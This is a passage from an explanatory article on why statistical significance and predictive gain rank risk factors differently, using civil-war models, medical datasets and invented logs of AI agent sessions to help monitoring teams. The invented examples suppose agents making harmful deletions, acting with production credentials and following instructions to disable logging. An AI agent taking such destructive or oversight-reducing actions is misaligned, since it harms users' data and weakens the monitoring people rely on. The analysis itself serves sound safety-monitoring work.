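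The DeLong test was designed to compare two diagnostic markers. It is unsuitable for comparing scores from two models fitted to the same patients when one model contains all the factors in the other. Pepe and colleagues suggest that this misuse may explain why many researchers consider the AUC insensitive to improvements. In simulations in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, a test based on the AUC of an idealised model had much more power than the DeLong test. Its power almost exactly matched that of the likelihood-ratio test, at about 95% with 120 cases in each group. However, the likelihood-ratio test was less reliable in small samples like factor B's. With 60 cases in one group and 30 in the other, it gave false alarms 10% of the time instead of 5%.

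A non-significant change in AUC is therefore weak evidence that a factor adds nothing. But a rise of 0.007 in the AUC is small whatever its p-value, so this doesn't make body mass index a useful predictor. Pepe and colleagues recommend testing once whether the factor is associated with the outcome, then estimating, rather than testing, how much it improves prediction. Their equivalence applies to the true risks in the population, so it is consistent with the earlier result that adding a real cause can make an analyst's predictions worse.

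### Sets of factors

Factors can also predict well together without being significant separately. Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) examined how significance differs from predictive value in *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, because genetics researchers had found many variants significantly linked to complex diseases but could not use them to make helpful predictions for individual patients. Lo and colleagues argued that significance and predictive value depend on different properties of the data. The same four researchers later set out the mathematics in *Estimating the theoretical error rate for prediction* (Chernoff, Lo and colleagues, 2017).

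Let $f_d(x)$ be the share of diseased people who have the combination of values $x$, and $f_h(x)$ the share of healthy people who have it. A significance test asks whether $f_d$ and $f_h$ are the same. A forecaster has one person's $x$ and has to decide which of the two groups that person came from. If both groups are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to choose the group in which $x$ is more common. Its error rate is

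$$\theta_e = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min(f_d(x), f_h(x))$$

With harmful sessions in place of diseased people, the error rate $\theta_e$ is ½(0.50 + 0.45) = 0.475 for factor A, barely better than a coin toss. For factor B it is 0.354, if the shares in the sample are the true ones. For a single yes/no factor, this error rate is 1 minus the AUC. More data make a researcher surer that $f_d$ and $f_h$ differ but don't change $\theta_e$.

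Chernoff and colleagues point out that if factors matter only in combination, none of them may be significant separately. In an invented example, an agent's instruction file either permits deletions or forbids them, and the user either asks for a deletion or doesn't, with 100 sessions for each of the four combinations. The agent makes a harmful deletion in 20% of sessions when the file and the request conflict, and in 2% when they agree. The risk is 11% for either kind of file, and also 11% whether or not the user asks for a deletion, so each factor alone has an AUC of 0.5 and a p-value of 1. A variable recording whether the file and the request conflict has an AUC of 0.73.

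That column would also pass a significance test easily, with a $z$ of 5.8, so the problem is testing factors one at a time. Testing combinations instead is difficult because their number grows quickly. Chernoff and colleagues discuss a breast cancer study that measured 4,918 genes in 97 patients, and those genes form about 12 million pairs. With larger sets of genes, most combinations of values occur in at most one patient.

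Their answer is a score called $I$, which they use to select small sets of variables. With $n$ people in each group, of whom $n_{dx}$ diseased and $n_{hx}$ healthy people have combination $x$,

$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x (n_{dx} - n_{hx})^2$$

An ordinary chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the number of people with that combination, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. $I$ omits this division, which gives common combinations more weight. Useless variables lower $I$ because they split the data into smaller groups. The selection method, partition retention, starts with a random set of variables and repeatedly drops the one whose removal raises $I$ the most, until no removal raises it.

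Useless variables can make predictions less accurate. Chernoff and colleagues simulated sets of six genetic variants in which only one affected the disease, with 100 people in each group. The best possible rule had an error rate of 18%. A rule that assigned each combination of variants to the group where it was more common in the sample had an average error of about 12.5% on that sample and 33% on new people.

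On the breast cancer data, partition retention reduced the error rate from about 30% to 8%, using 18 small sets of genes. None of the sets had much predictive power alone. The best set contained five genes with individual p-values of 0.003, 0.008, 0.15, 0.54 and 0.9. Their joint p-value was 0.005, far above the threshold of 0.0000007 after correcting for the number of candidates, so filtering by significance would have discarded all five.

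This result is striking, but it comes from 97 patients in a dataset that scientists had already studied for more than ten years. It does show that filtering predictors by their individual p-values can remove useful ones. To check whether records of AI behaviour contain many such combinations, a researcher could compare a model that allows combinations with one that doesn't.

### Searching through many factors

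About one useless factor in 20 passes the 0.05 threshold by chance, so even a short list of factors can easily produce a false finding. *P values and the search for significance* describes a study of ten independent measurements, none of which is really associated with blood pressure. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. For the 12 factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied, it would be 46% if none had any effect.

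The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Factor A, with a p-value of about 0.0016, would still be significant if it were one of 20 factors tested (threshold 0.0025), but not if it were one of 50 (threshold 0.001). The correction requires a full count of the tests, which can be hard to get. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* describes how researchers can find significant results in pure noise by excluding data in different ways, examining different interactions or controlling for different factors. An analyst of agent logs has all of these choices and must also choose among several definitions of harm.

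Predictive rankings have this problem too. Some factor will always have the best held-out score, even if every factor in the table is useless, and the winner's score will usually be too high because the analyst picked it for being high. If 100 useless factors each have one weight, about 16 will improve the AIC and about 5 will have a p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction to the p-values keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* (Chén, Bodelet and colleagues, 2023) defends p-values partly as a shared standard that lets researchers compare and reproduce each other's findings, including when selecting features for predictive models. A published list of risk factors needs control over false findings, especially if companies or regulators will spend money on each item. A ranking of predictive gains provides that control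 only if the analyst adds intervals or tests.

Selecting factors by significance also inflates the estimates that pass. As *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains, an analyst is more likely to select a factor if chance has made its coefficient too large, particularly in a small dataset. Suppose that factor A's true odds ratio is 1.22, but a researcher has only 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful. The estimated odds ratio must be about 1.49 or more to be significant at the 0.05 level. About one sample in six will give an estimate that high, and the median of those estimates will be about 1.6. As with task length in the earlier regression example, almost all of them would make forecasts less accurate than ignoring the factor would.

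A large, significant estimate from a small or noisy study is weak evidence that the true effect is large, because an estimate from such a study has to be large to reach significance. Researchers sometimes reason instead that an effect must be strong if it reached significance in such a study. The blog post *What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger* (2017) calls this a fallacy and finds it in an argument by the economist James Heckman.

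### Large logs

More data reduce this exaggeration but make significance easier to reach. If harm occurred in 1% of the 635,886 GitHub sessions, and half of all sessions had some factor, the factor would be significant if at least about 51.2% of the harmful sessions had it, compared with 50% of the harmless ones. At that threshold, its AUC would be 0.506. This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent.

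Some statisticians claim that in real data almost no association is exactly zero, so almost every factor will become significant if the sample is large enough. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writing on this claim, includes a 1938 paper by the statistician Joseph Berkson. He asserted that a chi-squared test would always reject a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 real observations of any physical quantity. Berkson added that it is "no test at all" if the analyst already knows the result.

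The anthology's main explanation is that networks of shared causes link most real-world variables. In agent logs, long tasks may come with broad permissions, particular models and experienced users, and each of these may be slightly associated with harm. Chance doesn't explain such links. When the editor simulated 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each, only 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1. However, the general claim is supported mostly by experience and argument, and by only a few large datasets.

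The claim is less damaging to experiments. When a tester chooses at random which sessions get a prompt change, user experience and task length can't create an association between that change and harm, except by chance. The effect is still unlikely to be exactly zero, since almost any wording change slightly alters the probabilities of a language model's outputs. But a significant result is at least good evidence of the effect's direction.

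In a large log, a small p-value is a poor guide to how much a factor matters, yet researchers often rank factors by it. Ziliak and McCloskey read all 137 full-length papers that used significance tests in the *American Economic Review* in the 1990s. They judged that 82% mistook statistical significance for economic importance, and that only 33% avoided ranking coefficients by the size of the test statistic.

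Testing against a more useful hypothesis would help. In a 1954 paper quoted in the anthology, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann pointed out that researchers usually want to reject a hypothesis only if it is wrong by enough to matter. A monitoring team might decide that a factor with an AUC below 0.55 isn't worth an alarm. Factor A's interval, from 0.51 to 0.54, then shows that the association is real but too weak to use. Factor B's interval, from 0.47 to 0.82, shows that the team needs more data.

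A weak predictor can still matter to a developer. Half of all sessions have factor A, so if it causes the whole difference in risk, removing it would prevent about 99 of the 1,000 harmful sessions. Ziliak and McCloskey themselves quote the economist Francis Edgeworth, who argued in 1885 that a difference of 3% or much less may well be important for science.

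## What happened when both rankings were made from the same data?

Political scientists have ranked the suspected causes of civil war both by statistical significance and by how much each improves prediction, and have argued about the results for more than a decade. Outbreaks of civil war, like harmful behaviour by AI agents, are rare and have many suspected causes. Health researchers have made similar comparisons of the two rankings, with less argument.

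### Two models of civil war

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003) listed poverty, political instability, rough terrain and large populations among the conditions that favour civil war. A rival model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on economic opportunities for rebels. Both models are logistic regressions. Kindel (2016) names the World Bank and the US House of Representatives among the bodies that used such work to guide policy, in a set of seminar slides titled *Prediction and cross validation*.

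Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, re-examined both models by counting how many outbreaks of war each had given a probability above 0.5. Fearon and Laitin's model identified none of 107 outbreaks by this threshold. Collier and Hoeffler's identified 3 of 46 and produced five false alarms. These counts are in-sample, so the models missed nearly all of the wars in the data used to fit them.

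Ward, Greenhill and Bakke then removed one variable at a time, refitted the model, and compared the change in AUC with the variable's p-value. If significance were a good guide to prediction, removing the variables with the lowest p-values would reduce the AUC most. The p-values matched the changes in AUC poorly, so they concluded that the usual focus on significance can distort researchers' view of what matters most. They wanted cross-validation to become a normal part of conflict research, and warned that without it the field would make little progress beyond naming GDP per capita and population as the main causes.

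A regression in *Not-so-average after all* (Radean and Beger, 2025) shows how a mismatch can arise. It used nearly the same variables as Fearon and Laitin's earlier regression, with 7,140 rows that each covered one country in one year between 1945 and 2000. Five of its 11 factors were significant. The $z$ column below gives each coefficient divided by its standard error. The last three factors are on a logarithmic scale, so their odds ratios are for a 2.7-fold increase.

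| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | z | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political instability in the previous three years | 1.30 | 0.21 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| State less than two years old | 1.79 | 0.32 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| GDP per capita | −0.36 | 0.12 | −3.0 | 0.70 |
| Population | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Mountainous terrain | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Instability and new statehood rank well above GDP and population by significance. But new statehood is rare, so it can't raise the AUC much, like the instruction to skip confirmations in the earlier invented table. GDP and population differ between almost any two countries, so they can improve the ordering more.

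### How bad were the forecasts?

In Radean and Beger's regression, the average risk of an outbreak is 1.6% a year and the highest for any country is 53.2%. Even an accurate model of such a rare event would almost never give a probability above 0.5, so catching none of 107 wars is less of a failure than it sounds.

The models do much better when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In Kindel's cross-validation, with four randomly chosen groups, the AUC was 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's. Kindel's slides give overfitting as the problem that Ward, Greenhill and Bakke identified. Overfitting doesn't explain the counts, because an overfitted model does well on the data it was fitted to and badly on new cases, whereas these models missed most wars in the data they were fitted to.

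Random groups are also a lenient test, because a country's 1985 data can be used for training while its 1986 data is held out. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) ran a harder test in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*. They fitted Fearon and Laitin's model to data ending in 1999 and used it to forecast the next ten years, in which 33 civil wars began. The model predicted two of them with no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, and 15 with 256 false alarms at a threshold of 0.1. Its AUC was 0.65, below Kindel's 0.74.

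Their method partly explains the number of false alarms. They kept each country's features at their 1999 values and let the probabilities accumulate until a war began. Nigeria's risk was 15% for 2000, 27% for 2001 and 54% by 2004, when a war began. The 54% is the chance of an outbreak at some point in those five years, but they scored it as a forecast for 2004 alone. Adding up all the forecasts gives 81 outbreaks, and they concluded that the model vastly over-predicts war. In 2000, before the probabilities had accumulated, the forecasts added up to two outbreaks, and three occurred. At two a year, the model would have forecast about 20 over the decade, which is too few.

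The AUC for single years ranged from 0.35 to 0.85. Each year had only two to seven outbreaks, so much of that variation is probably due to chance.

### The replies

Defenders of the original models reply that the models were never meant to forecast. In *Civil War Narratives*, Fearon and Laitin (2005) wrote that their main aim was to find the factors that distinguish countries where civil wars began in the second half of the twentieth century from countries where none did. Ward, Metternich and colleagues accept this. When a 2012 opinion article in the *New York Times* cited Fearon and Laitin's work as evidence that political scientists forecast badly, Ward and colleagues called the claim "wildly off the mark".

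The reply answers the test on 2000–2009 well, but the in-sample test less well. A factor that distinguishes the countries that had wars from those that didn't should help to rank the existing cases, and the AUC measures how well a model ranks them. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke had also already conceded that the models may not have been intended for prediction. They objected that people drew policy advice from the significant coefficients without checking how well the models predicted.

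Another reply is that a factor's predictive power changes over time. In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Drew Bowlsby and colleagues re-tested an influential model of political instability. Its accuracy varied considerably between periods. It was highest in the years the original researchers had used to validate the model, and lower in more recent years. A ranking by predictive gain may therefore hold only for the period it was tested on. The same applies to a ranking by p-value, because a coefficient estimated from 50 years of data averages over periods in which the association may have differed.

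Forecasts can still be useful under these conditions. In 2010, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a probability of conflict for every country. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* later reported that 30% of the wars of 2010–2018 had been given a probability of at least 50%. That figure isn't comparable with the counts of new outbreaks, because the model also forecast whether existing wars would continue.

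David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) reported that a random forest predicted civil war outbreaks far better than logistic regression did. Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg challenged this result in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (2019). They objected that Muchlinski and colleagues had used a single round of cross-validation both to tune the forest and to estimate its error, which makes the error look too small. When Neunhoeffer and Sternberg did the validation correctly, they could not reproduce the findings. Breiman advised trusting the list of important variables from whichever model predicts better, so the challenge also left it unclear whether to prefer the forest's list.

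### Policy by average effect

Radean and Beger themselves object to basing policy on a factor's average effect. In their regression, multiplying GDP per capita by 2.7 lowers the average risk of war by 0.5 percentage points, from 1.6% to 1.1%. A government might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort, but the same increase lowers the risk by 9 points for Indonesia in 1950, the case with the highest risk. Only 43% of the cases have an effect inside the confidence interval of the average. Radean and Beger recommend that researchers report the effect for every case, particularly when the cases are countries or other things that people care about individually.

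This is good advice about reporting, but the regression contains no separate evidence that wealth matters more in Indonesia. It assumes that the same increase in wealth multiplies every country's odds of war by about 0.70, which takes many more percentage points off a risk of 53% than off a risk of 1.6%. If the true odds ratio is different in countries close to war, the figure of 9 points is wrong. The figure also depends on the assumption that GDP itself reduces the risk.

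The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If production credentials multiplied the odds of harm by 2.67 in every session, they would raise a risk of 2% to about 5%, and a risk of 30% to about 53%. A developer could not learn from a p-value or an AUC that withdrawing credentials from the riskiest sessions lowers the risk most per session.

Radean and Beger also describe GDP as one of the best predictors of civil war, on the grounds that its coefficient is large and statistically significant. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke had warned against this inference 15 years earlier in the same journal.

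### Simulations and medical data

Bzdok, Engemann and Thirion (2020), in *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine*, compared significance with prediction on a much larger scale, using linear regression throughout. They generated datasets with 40 variables and between 50 and 100,000 cases, varying how many of the variables mattered, how strongly those variables were correlated, how much noise there was, and whether the true relationships were linear. For each of the 113,400 combinations, they recorded the smallest p-value of any variable and the best held-out R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average.

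According to the abstract of *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine*, even weak predictive performance usually came with significant associations, "but not vice versa". Models with a significant variable had held-out R² values ranging from almost 0 to almost 1.

Part of this result comes from the design. If 40 variables are all useless, the smallest of their p-values will be below 0.05 about 87% of the time, so finding one significant variable is a very easy test to pass. Comparing that variable's significance with the whole model's accuracy also doesn't show whether the best variable by one measure is the best by the other.

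Extra noise reduced predictive accuracy more than it reduced significance. Strong correlation between the variables reduced significance more than accuracy. It raised the p-values because the regression couldn't separate the effects of similar variables, but accurate predictions don't require separating them. With 100,000 cases, the two measures mostly agreed, unlike in the earlier example, where factor A was significant in 100,000 sessions but nearly useless. This is probably because most of the simulated effects were much stronger than factor A's.

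Bzdok and colleagues also analysed four medical datasets that are common in statistics teaching. In one, they predicted the lung capacity of 654 healthy people from age, height, sex and smoking. All four predictors were statistically significant, but height alone gave a held-out R² of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for all four together. A clinic could therefore forecast lung capacity almost as well from height alone, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that smoking doesn't matter to the lungs.

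In another, they predicted the weight of 189 newborn babies from eight measures. Three were significant: the mother's weight, a history of hypertension, and uterine irritability, which had the lowest p-value at 0.002. The R² was 0.14 in-sample and only 0.08 on held-out babies. Significance here was real but weak evidence of predictive accuracy, and the forecasts would be of little use to a hospital.

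The other two datasets are less convincing evidence that good predictors can fail significance tests. Among 87 men with prostate cancer, none of eight measures was significantly associated with the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein used in cancer screening, yet together they gave a held-out R² of 0.42. An R² that high with eight measures and 87 men implies that the measures are very clearly significant as a group. Separate tests can fail to show this if the measures overlap.

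In a regression on ten measures from 442 diabetes patients, only body mass index was significant, with a p-value of 0.01. Used alone, it gave a held-out R² of 0.03, and adding a blood measurement called s5 raised this to 0.42. In a regression on just those two measures, that improvement would give s5 a $z$ of about 17. Either the other eight measures duplicate most of the information in s5, or the reported figures contain an error, so this example is poor evidence that a strong predictor can fail to reach significance.

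### Air pressure and attendance

The most complete comparison for a single factor comes from a psychiatric day-care unit in Japan. In *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance*, Okuma, Ishige and Kikuchi (2026) examined whether atmospheric pressure was associated with daily attendance. They chose this factor before fitting any models. Their four years of records each had 262 to 266 usable days, and average attendance was about 15 to 18 patients a day.

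Patients attended on assigned weekdays, and the programme repeated every two weeks, so the baseline model used the day of the week and the attendance 14 days earlier. Okuma and colleagues added the day's air pressure and fitted a count regression separately to each year. Higher pressure was significantly associated with higher attendance in all four years. An increase of 10 hectopascals, about one and a half standard deviations, was associated with roughly 0.5 to 1 extra patient.

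To measure predictive gain, they trained the models on the early part of each year, tested them on the days that followed, and then moved the boundary forward, five times in all. They also ran an ordinary five-fold cross-validation that ignored the order of the days. The column of expected gains below is a rough calculation from the p-values and confidence intervals, using the AIC's penalty of 2.

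| Year from April | p-value | Baseline held-out R² | Expected gain in R² | Gain, tested on later days | Gain, ordinary cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.007 | 0.667 | +0.007 | +0.003 | +0.004 |
| 2023 | 0.039 | 0.582 | +0.004 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| 2024 | 0.020 | 0.553 | +0.006 | −0.018 | +0.003 |
| 2025 | below 0.001 | 0.693 | +0.023 | +0.030 | +0.025 |

Okuma and colleagues conclude that a repeatedly significant factor had small and unstable predictive value. Adding pressure changed the average error by between −0.06 and +0.04 patients a day, which is too little to affect staffing decisions.

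The table also shows that the p-values and the held-out scores don't conflict. With about 265 days and a baseline that already explains more than half of the variation, a p-value of 0.02 implies a gain of less than 0.01 in R². The gains in ordinary cross-validation were close to the expected ones in every year. The four significant results already implied that the factor was nearly useless for forecasting, so it would be a mistake to treat them as signs of usefulness.

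The gain from adding pressure also depended on what the baseline contained. When Okuma and colleagues left attendance 14 days earlier out of the baseline, pressure improved the R² for 2022 by 0.033 instead of 0.003. Past attendance evidently contained most of the information that pressure could add that year. An AI developer who tests a new warning signal against an empty baseline could similarly overestimate what it adds, if the existing monitor already picks up most of the same sessions.

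Significance also depended on which other variables were included. The 2022 association disappeared when Okuma and colleagues controlled for the time of year. The 2023 association fell by about half, and was no longer significant, when they controlled for rain. They suggest that high pressure may partly be a marker of settled weather, though they can't establish this from their data.

Only the 2025 association remained significant after every adjustment. Okuma and colleagues regard it as weak evidence. They calculate that if pressure had no association with attendance in any year, the chance of at least one of the four years staying significant throughout could be as high as 18.5%. That calculation uses the 0.05 threshold, but every 2025 p-value was below 0.001, and with that threshold the same calculation gives about 0.4%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 2025 association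 if the models' assumptions held, but something else that varied with pressure that year could still explain it.

### Where the rankings agreed

The strongest factor was often the same by both measures. Height had the largest coefficient in the lung data and was the best single predictor. Cancer volume was the best single predictor in the prostate data and had the lowest p-value, although at 0.081 that p-value missed the significance threshold. Air pressure had both its lowest p-value and its largest predictive gain in 2025.

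In the medical data, the two rankings differed mostly in how many predictors to keep. A significance cut-off of 0.05 kept age, sex and smoking in the lung data, where they added almost nothing to the forecasts, and excluded cancer volume in the prostate data, where it was useful. In the civil war models, the order itself differed. Those models combined rare yes/no factors, such as new statehood, with factors like GDP that vary across every case. Tables of agent sessions often have the same mixture, with a rare instruction in one column and task length in another, so their rankings are more likely to resemble the civil war case than the medical ones.

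## How is one factor's contribution to prediction measured?

A factor's predictive gain depends on what else the model contains, the type of model, the score used, and whether the analyst deletes the factor or scrambles its values. In the Japanese attendance data, for example, air pressure improved the R² for 2022 by 0.033 with one baseline model and by 0.003 with another.

### The procedure

The basic method is to fit one model with the factor and one without it, then compare their scores on held-out cases.

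1. **Fix the moment of prediction.** A monitoring team might want a forecast before a session starts, or after the tenth tool call.
2. **Admit only factors known by then.** Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, set the same rule for forecasts about patients. They add that the model's users must be able to obtain the factor. In one review they cite, 44 of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis included predictors that ordinary clinics were unlikely to measure.
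3. **State the baseline model.** To find out what a new warning signal would add, the baseline should contain everything the existing monitor uses.
4. **Add the factor and refit.** The analyst estimates every weight again, because the other weights change when a related factor enters. Any tuning or selection of factors also has to be repeated, using the training cases alone.
5. **Score both models on the same held-out cases.**
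6. **Repeat over the splits** until every case has been held out. Which cases to hold out together is a separate decision.
7. **Report the paired differences with an interval.** For each held-out case, subtract the loss with the factor from the loss without it, then average.

Ordinary cross-validation is better for step 6 than repeatedly drawing a fresh random test set. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) proved in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that repeated random splits add noise because some cases happen to be tested more often than others. Cross-validation with equal groups tests every case equally often.

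If the analyst calculates the AUC within each group and averages the results, the average compares harmful cases only with harmless cases from the same group. This adds noise, which grows with the number of groups. With eight harmful sessions, as in the test that produced factor B, at least two of ten groups would have no harmful session and therefore no AUC. The analyst can use fewer groups and spread the harmful cases evenly among them, or hold out each pair of one harmful and one harmless case in turn.

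### Five measures of importance

The procedure leaves open which baseline to use and what to do to the factor. Researchers have five common answers.

**Scoring a factor alone** means comparing forecasts based only on that factor with a baseline that forecasts the base rate for every case. This is simple, but the factor gets credit for information that other factors also carry.

In **removal**, the researcher fits a model with all the factors, refits it without one, and records how much the score on held-out data worsens. Statisticians call this "leave one covariate out", or LOCO. It measures how much the factor improves prediction when the model already includes all the others.

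**Permutation** keeps the fitted model and shuffles the factor's values among the held-out cases. Breiman used this method on the hepatitis data. It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to be refitted. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call the result "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), and define it as the model's loss after shuffling divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the factor, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss.

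**Conditional permutation** shuffles a factor's values only among cases that are similar on the other factors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) developed a version of it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* after finding that plain permutation favours correlated predictors.

**The Shapley value** adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the gain that the factor brings when its turn comes. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. With $d$ factors in a set $D$, and $v(S)$ as the score of a model that uses only the factors in $S$, factor $j$ receives

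$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus j}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup j) - v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley values of all the factors add up to the gain from using them together, which isn't generally true of the other four measures. However, calculating them requires a model for every subset of factors, which would mean 4,096 models for the 12 factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied. A popular shortcut called SAGE fits one model and simulates the smaller ones, usually by shuffling the omitted factors. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) explains that exact sampling from the correct distribution is intractable.

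### Two nearly identical factors

These measures disagree most when factors overlap. In an invented set of 1,000 sessions, 100 are harmful. The agent held production credentials in 80 of the harmful sessions and 90 of the harmless ones. A second factor, whether the agent's configuration file named the production server, has the same totals and differs from the first in only two sessions, both harmless.

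A logistic regression with both factors predicts clearly better than a constant forecast of the base rate. Its log loss is 0.211 instead of 0.325, and its AUC is about 0.85 instead of 0.5. The table gives each factor's contribution in log loss, assuming the sample proportions are the true ones.

| Measure | Credentials | Server named in file |
|---|---|---|
| Scored alone | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Removed, with the model refitted | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
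| Permuted, in a model with equal weights | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Permuted, in a model that uses credentials only | 0.226 | 0 |
| Permuted conditionally, in a model with equal weights | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Shapley value | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Removing either factor barely worsens prediction, because the other supplies the same information. Estimating an extra weight from 1,000 sessions adds about 0.0005 to log loss, so the held-out gain from including the second factor would be zero or slightly negative. An analyst who dropped every factor with no removal gain would drop both and raise log loss by 0.114. The safe way to prune a list is to delete one factor, refit, and measure the rest again. Efron's prostate data had the same redundancy on a larger scale, since he could delete hundreds of genes without making the forecasts worse.

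Another remedy is to remove related factors as a group. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists this as "leave-one-group-out" importance. Here it gives 0.114 for the pair. The analyst should decide which factors belong together before looking at the results.

Plain permutation gives each factor a substantial score, partly because shuffling creates many sessions of a kind that is rare in the real data. The two columns disagree in 0.2% of the real sessions, but in about 28% after the analyst shuffles the credentials column. The regression gives the sessions where they disagree a risk of 13%, a figure based on almost no evidence. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason, and propose versions that respect the relationships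 between factors.

Permutation and removal measure different things even without strange combinations. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that in an ordinary linear regression, shuffling a factor raises the squared error, on average, by twice the squared coefficient times the factor's variance. For such a model, permutation therefore adds no information beyond the coefficients and the spread of the factors. In the earlier example with permissions and task length, task length had a true coefficient of 0.4 and a variance of 1, so its permutation score would be about 0.32. Removing it and refitting would raise the squared error by only 0.058, because permissions provide most of the same information.

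A factor with no effect of its own can also get a high permutation score because it is correlated with one that has an effect. A letter on random forests, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, defends this as "not outright wrong", since importance has more than one meaning when predictors are correlated. The defence is reasonable because either column would be valuable to a monitor that could read only one of them, which their near-zero removal scores don't show. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the choice as a matter of degree. Their method has a threshold that moves the score towards a factor's overall association or towards what it adds to the others.

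The Shapley value divides the credit equally between the two columns, which is fair but can mislead a team deciding what to record. A third copy of the column would reduce each share to about 0.038 without changing the information in the data. With enough copies, each copy of the most useful signal in the log would rank below a weak factor recorded only once.

In *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach*, Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2026) deliberately produced this problem in real data. They used 11 measures of pain sensitivity to predict the sex of 125 volunteers. They then added a noisy copy of the best predictor, the threshold for pain from blunt pressure, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. The lasso kept four variables, including the original. A logistic regression on those four had a balanced accuracy of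 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. A regression on the eight rejected variables, which included the copy, still reached 0.71.

A second selection method, Boruta, kept both the original and the copy, and none of the classifiers trained on its nine rejected variables was clearly better than guessing. These accuracies come from tests on only 25 people at a time, so small differences between them mean little. An analyst who has selected a list of factors can easily check it by fitting a model to the rejected ones and seeing whether it still predicts harm.

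### The ranking depends on the type of model

In the earlier example of harmful deletions, harm was common only when the agent's instruction file conflicted with the user's request. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects would give both factors a weight of zero and would therefore rank them last. A decision tree can represent the conflict, but removing either factor from the tree lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.5, so each appears responsible for the whole gain of 0.23.

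*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) criticises both removing each factor and scoring each factor alone for how they handle such interactions. Here, removal counts the gain twice, while scoring each factor alone misses it. Each factor's Shapley value for the tree is 0.115.

Breiman pointed out that even models of the same type can predict about equally well while relying on different factors. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a factor among all models whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's loss. They call this collection of models a Rashomon set.

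When the columns for credentials and the configuration file are nearly identical, a regression that uses only credentials has a model reliance on credentials of 2.07, and one that uses only the configuration file has a reliance on credentials of 1. Their log losses are equal, and both are within 0.0004 of the regression with both factors. Whether credentials look essential or irrelevant therefore depends on which regression an analyst fits, so a range from 1 to at least 2.07 is more accurate than either value alone.

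An analyst can discard the factor, whichever model they use next, if the top of the range is low, while a high bottom means that every good model of that type relies heavily on it. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk with a secret formula. They fitted a flexible class of models to predict the score and found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in it. That conclusion assumes that one of their well-performing models relies on these factors as much as COMPAS does. The range is also difficult to calculate, and how to do so for neural networks remains an unsolved problem.

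The range also depends on the class of models that the analyst chose. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, try to remove that choice. They define a factor's importance as

$$\psi_s = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,s}, P_0)$$

$P_0$ is the population that the cases come from, and $V$ is any measure of predictive accuracy for which higher is better. $f_0$ is the best possible prediction rule using all the factors, and $f_{0,s}$ is the best possible rule without $s$, which can be one factor or a group of factors. $\psi_s$ is a property of the population, so in the deletion example it is 0.23 for each factor when $V$ is the AUC, even if the analyst fitted only a logistic regression. It can't be negative, because the best rule can ignore a useless factor.

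Nobody knows the best possible rule, so Williamson and colleagues estimate it with flexible machine learning and cross-validation. This works well with plenty of data, but with few harmful cases the algorithm may miss a pattern, and the estimate then reflects that failure as well as the factor's importance. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that machine learning can need several times as many cases as standard regression. For most logs of AI behaviour, ranking the factors with both a logistic regression and a flexible model would be sensible. A factor that ranks much higher in the flexible model probably predicts harm in combination with others or has a curved relationship with harm.

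### Choosing a score when harm is rare

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are harmful. A rare factor, such as an instruction to disable logging, is present in 100 sessions, of which 50 are harmful. Factor A, from the earlier example, is present in about half of all sessions, and 1.1% of those sessions are harmful, compared with 1% overall.

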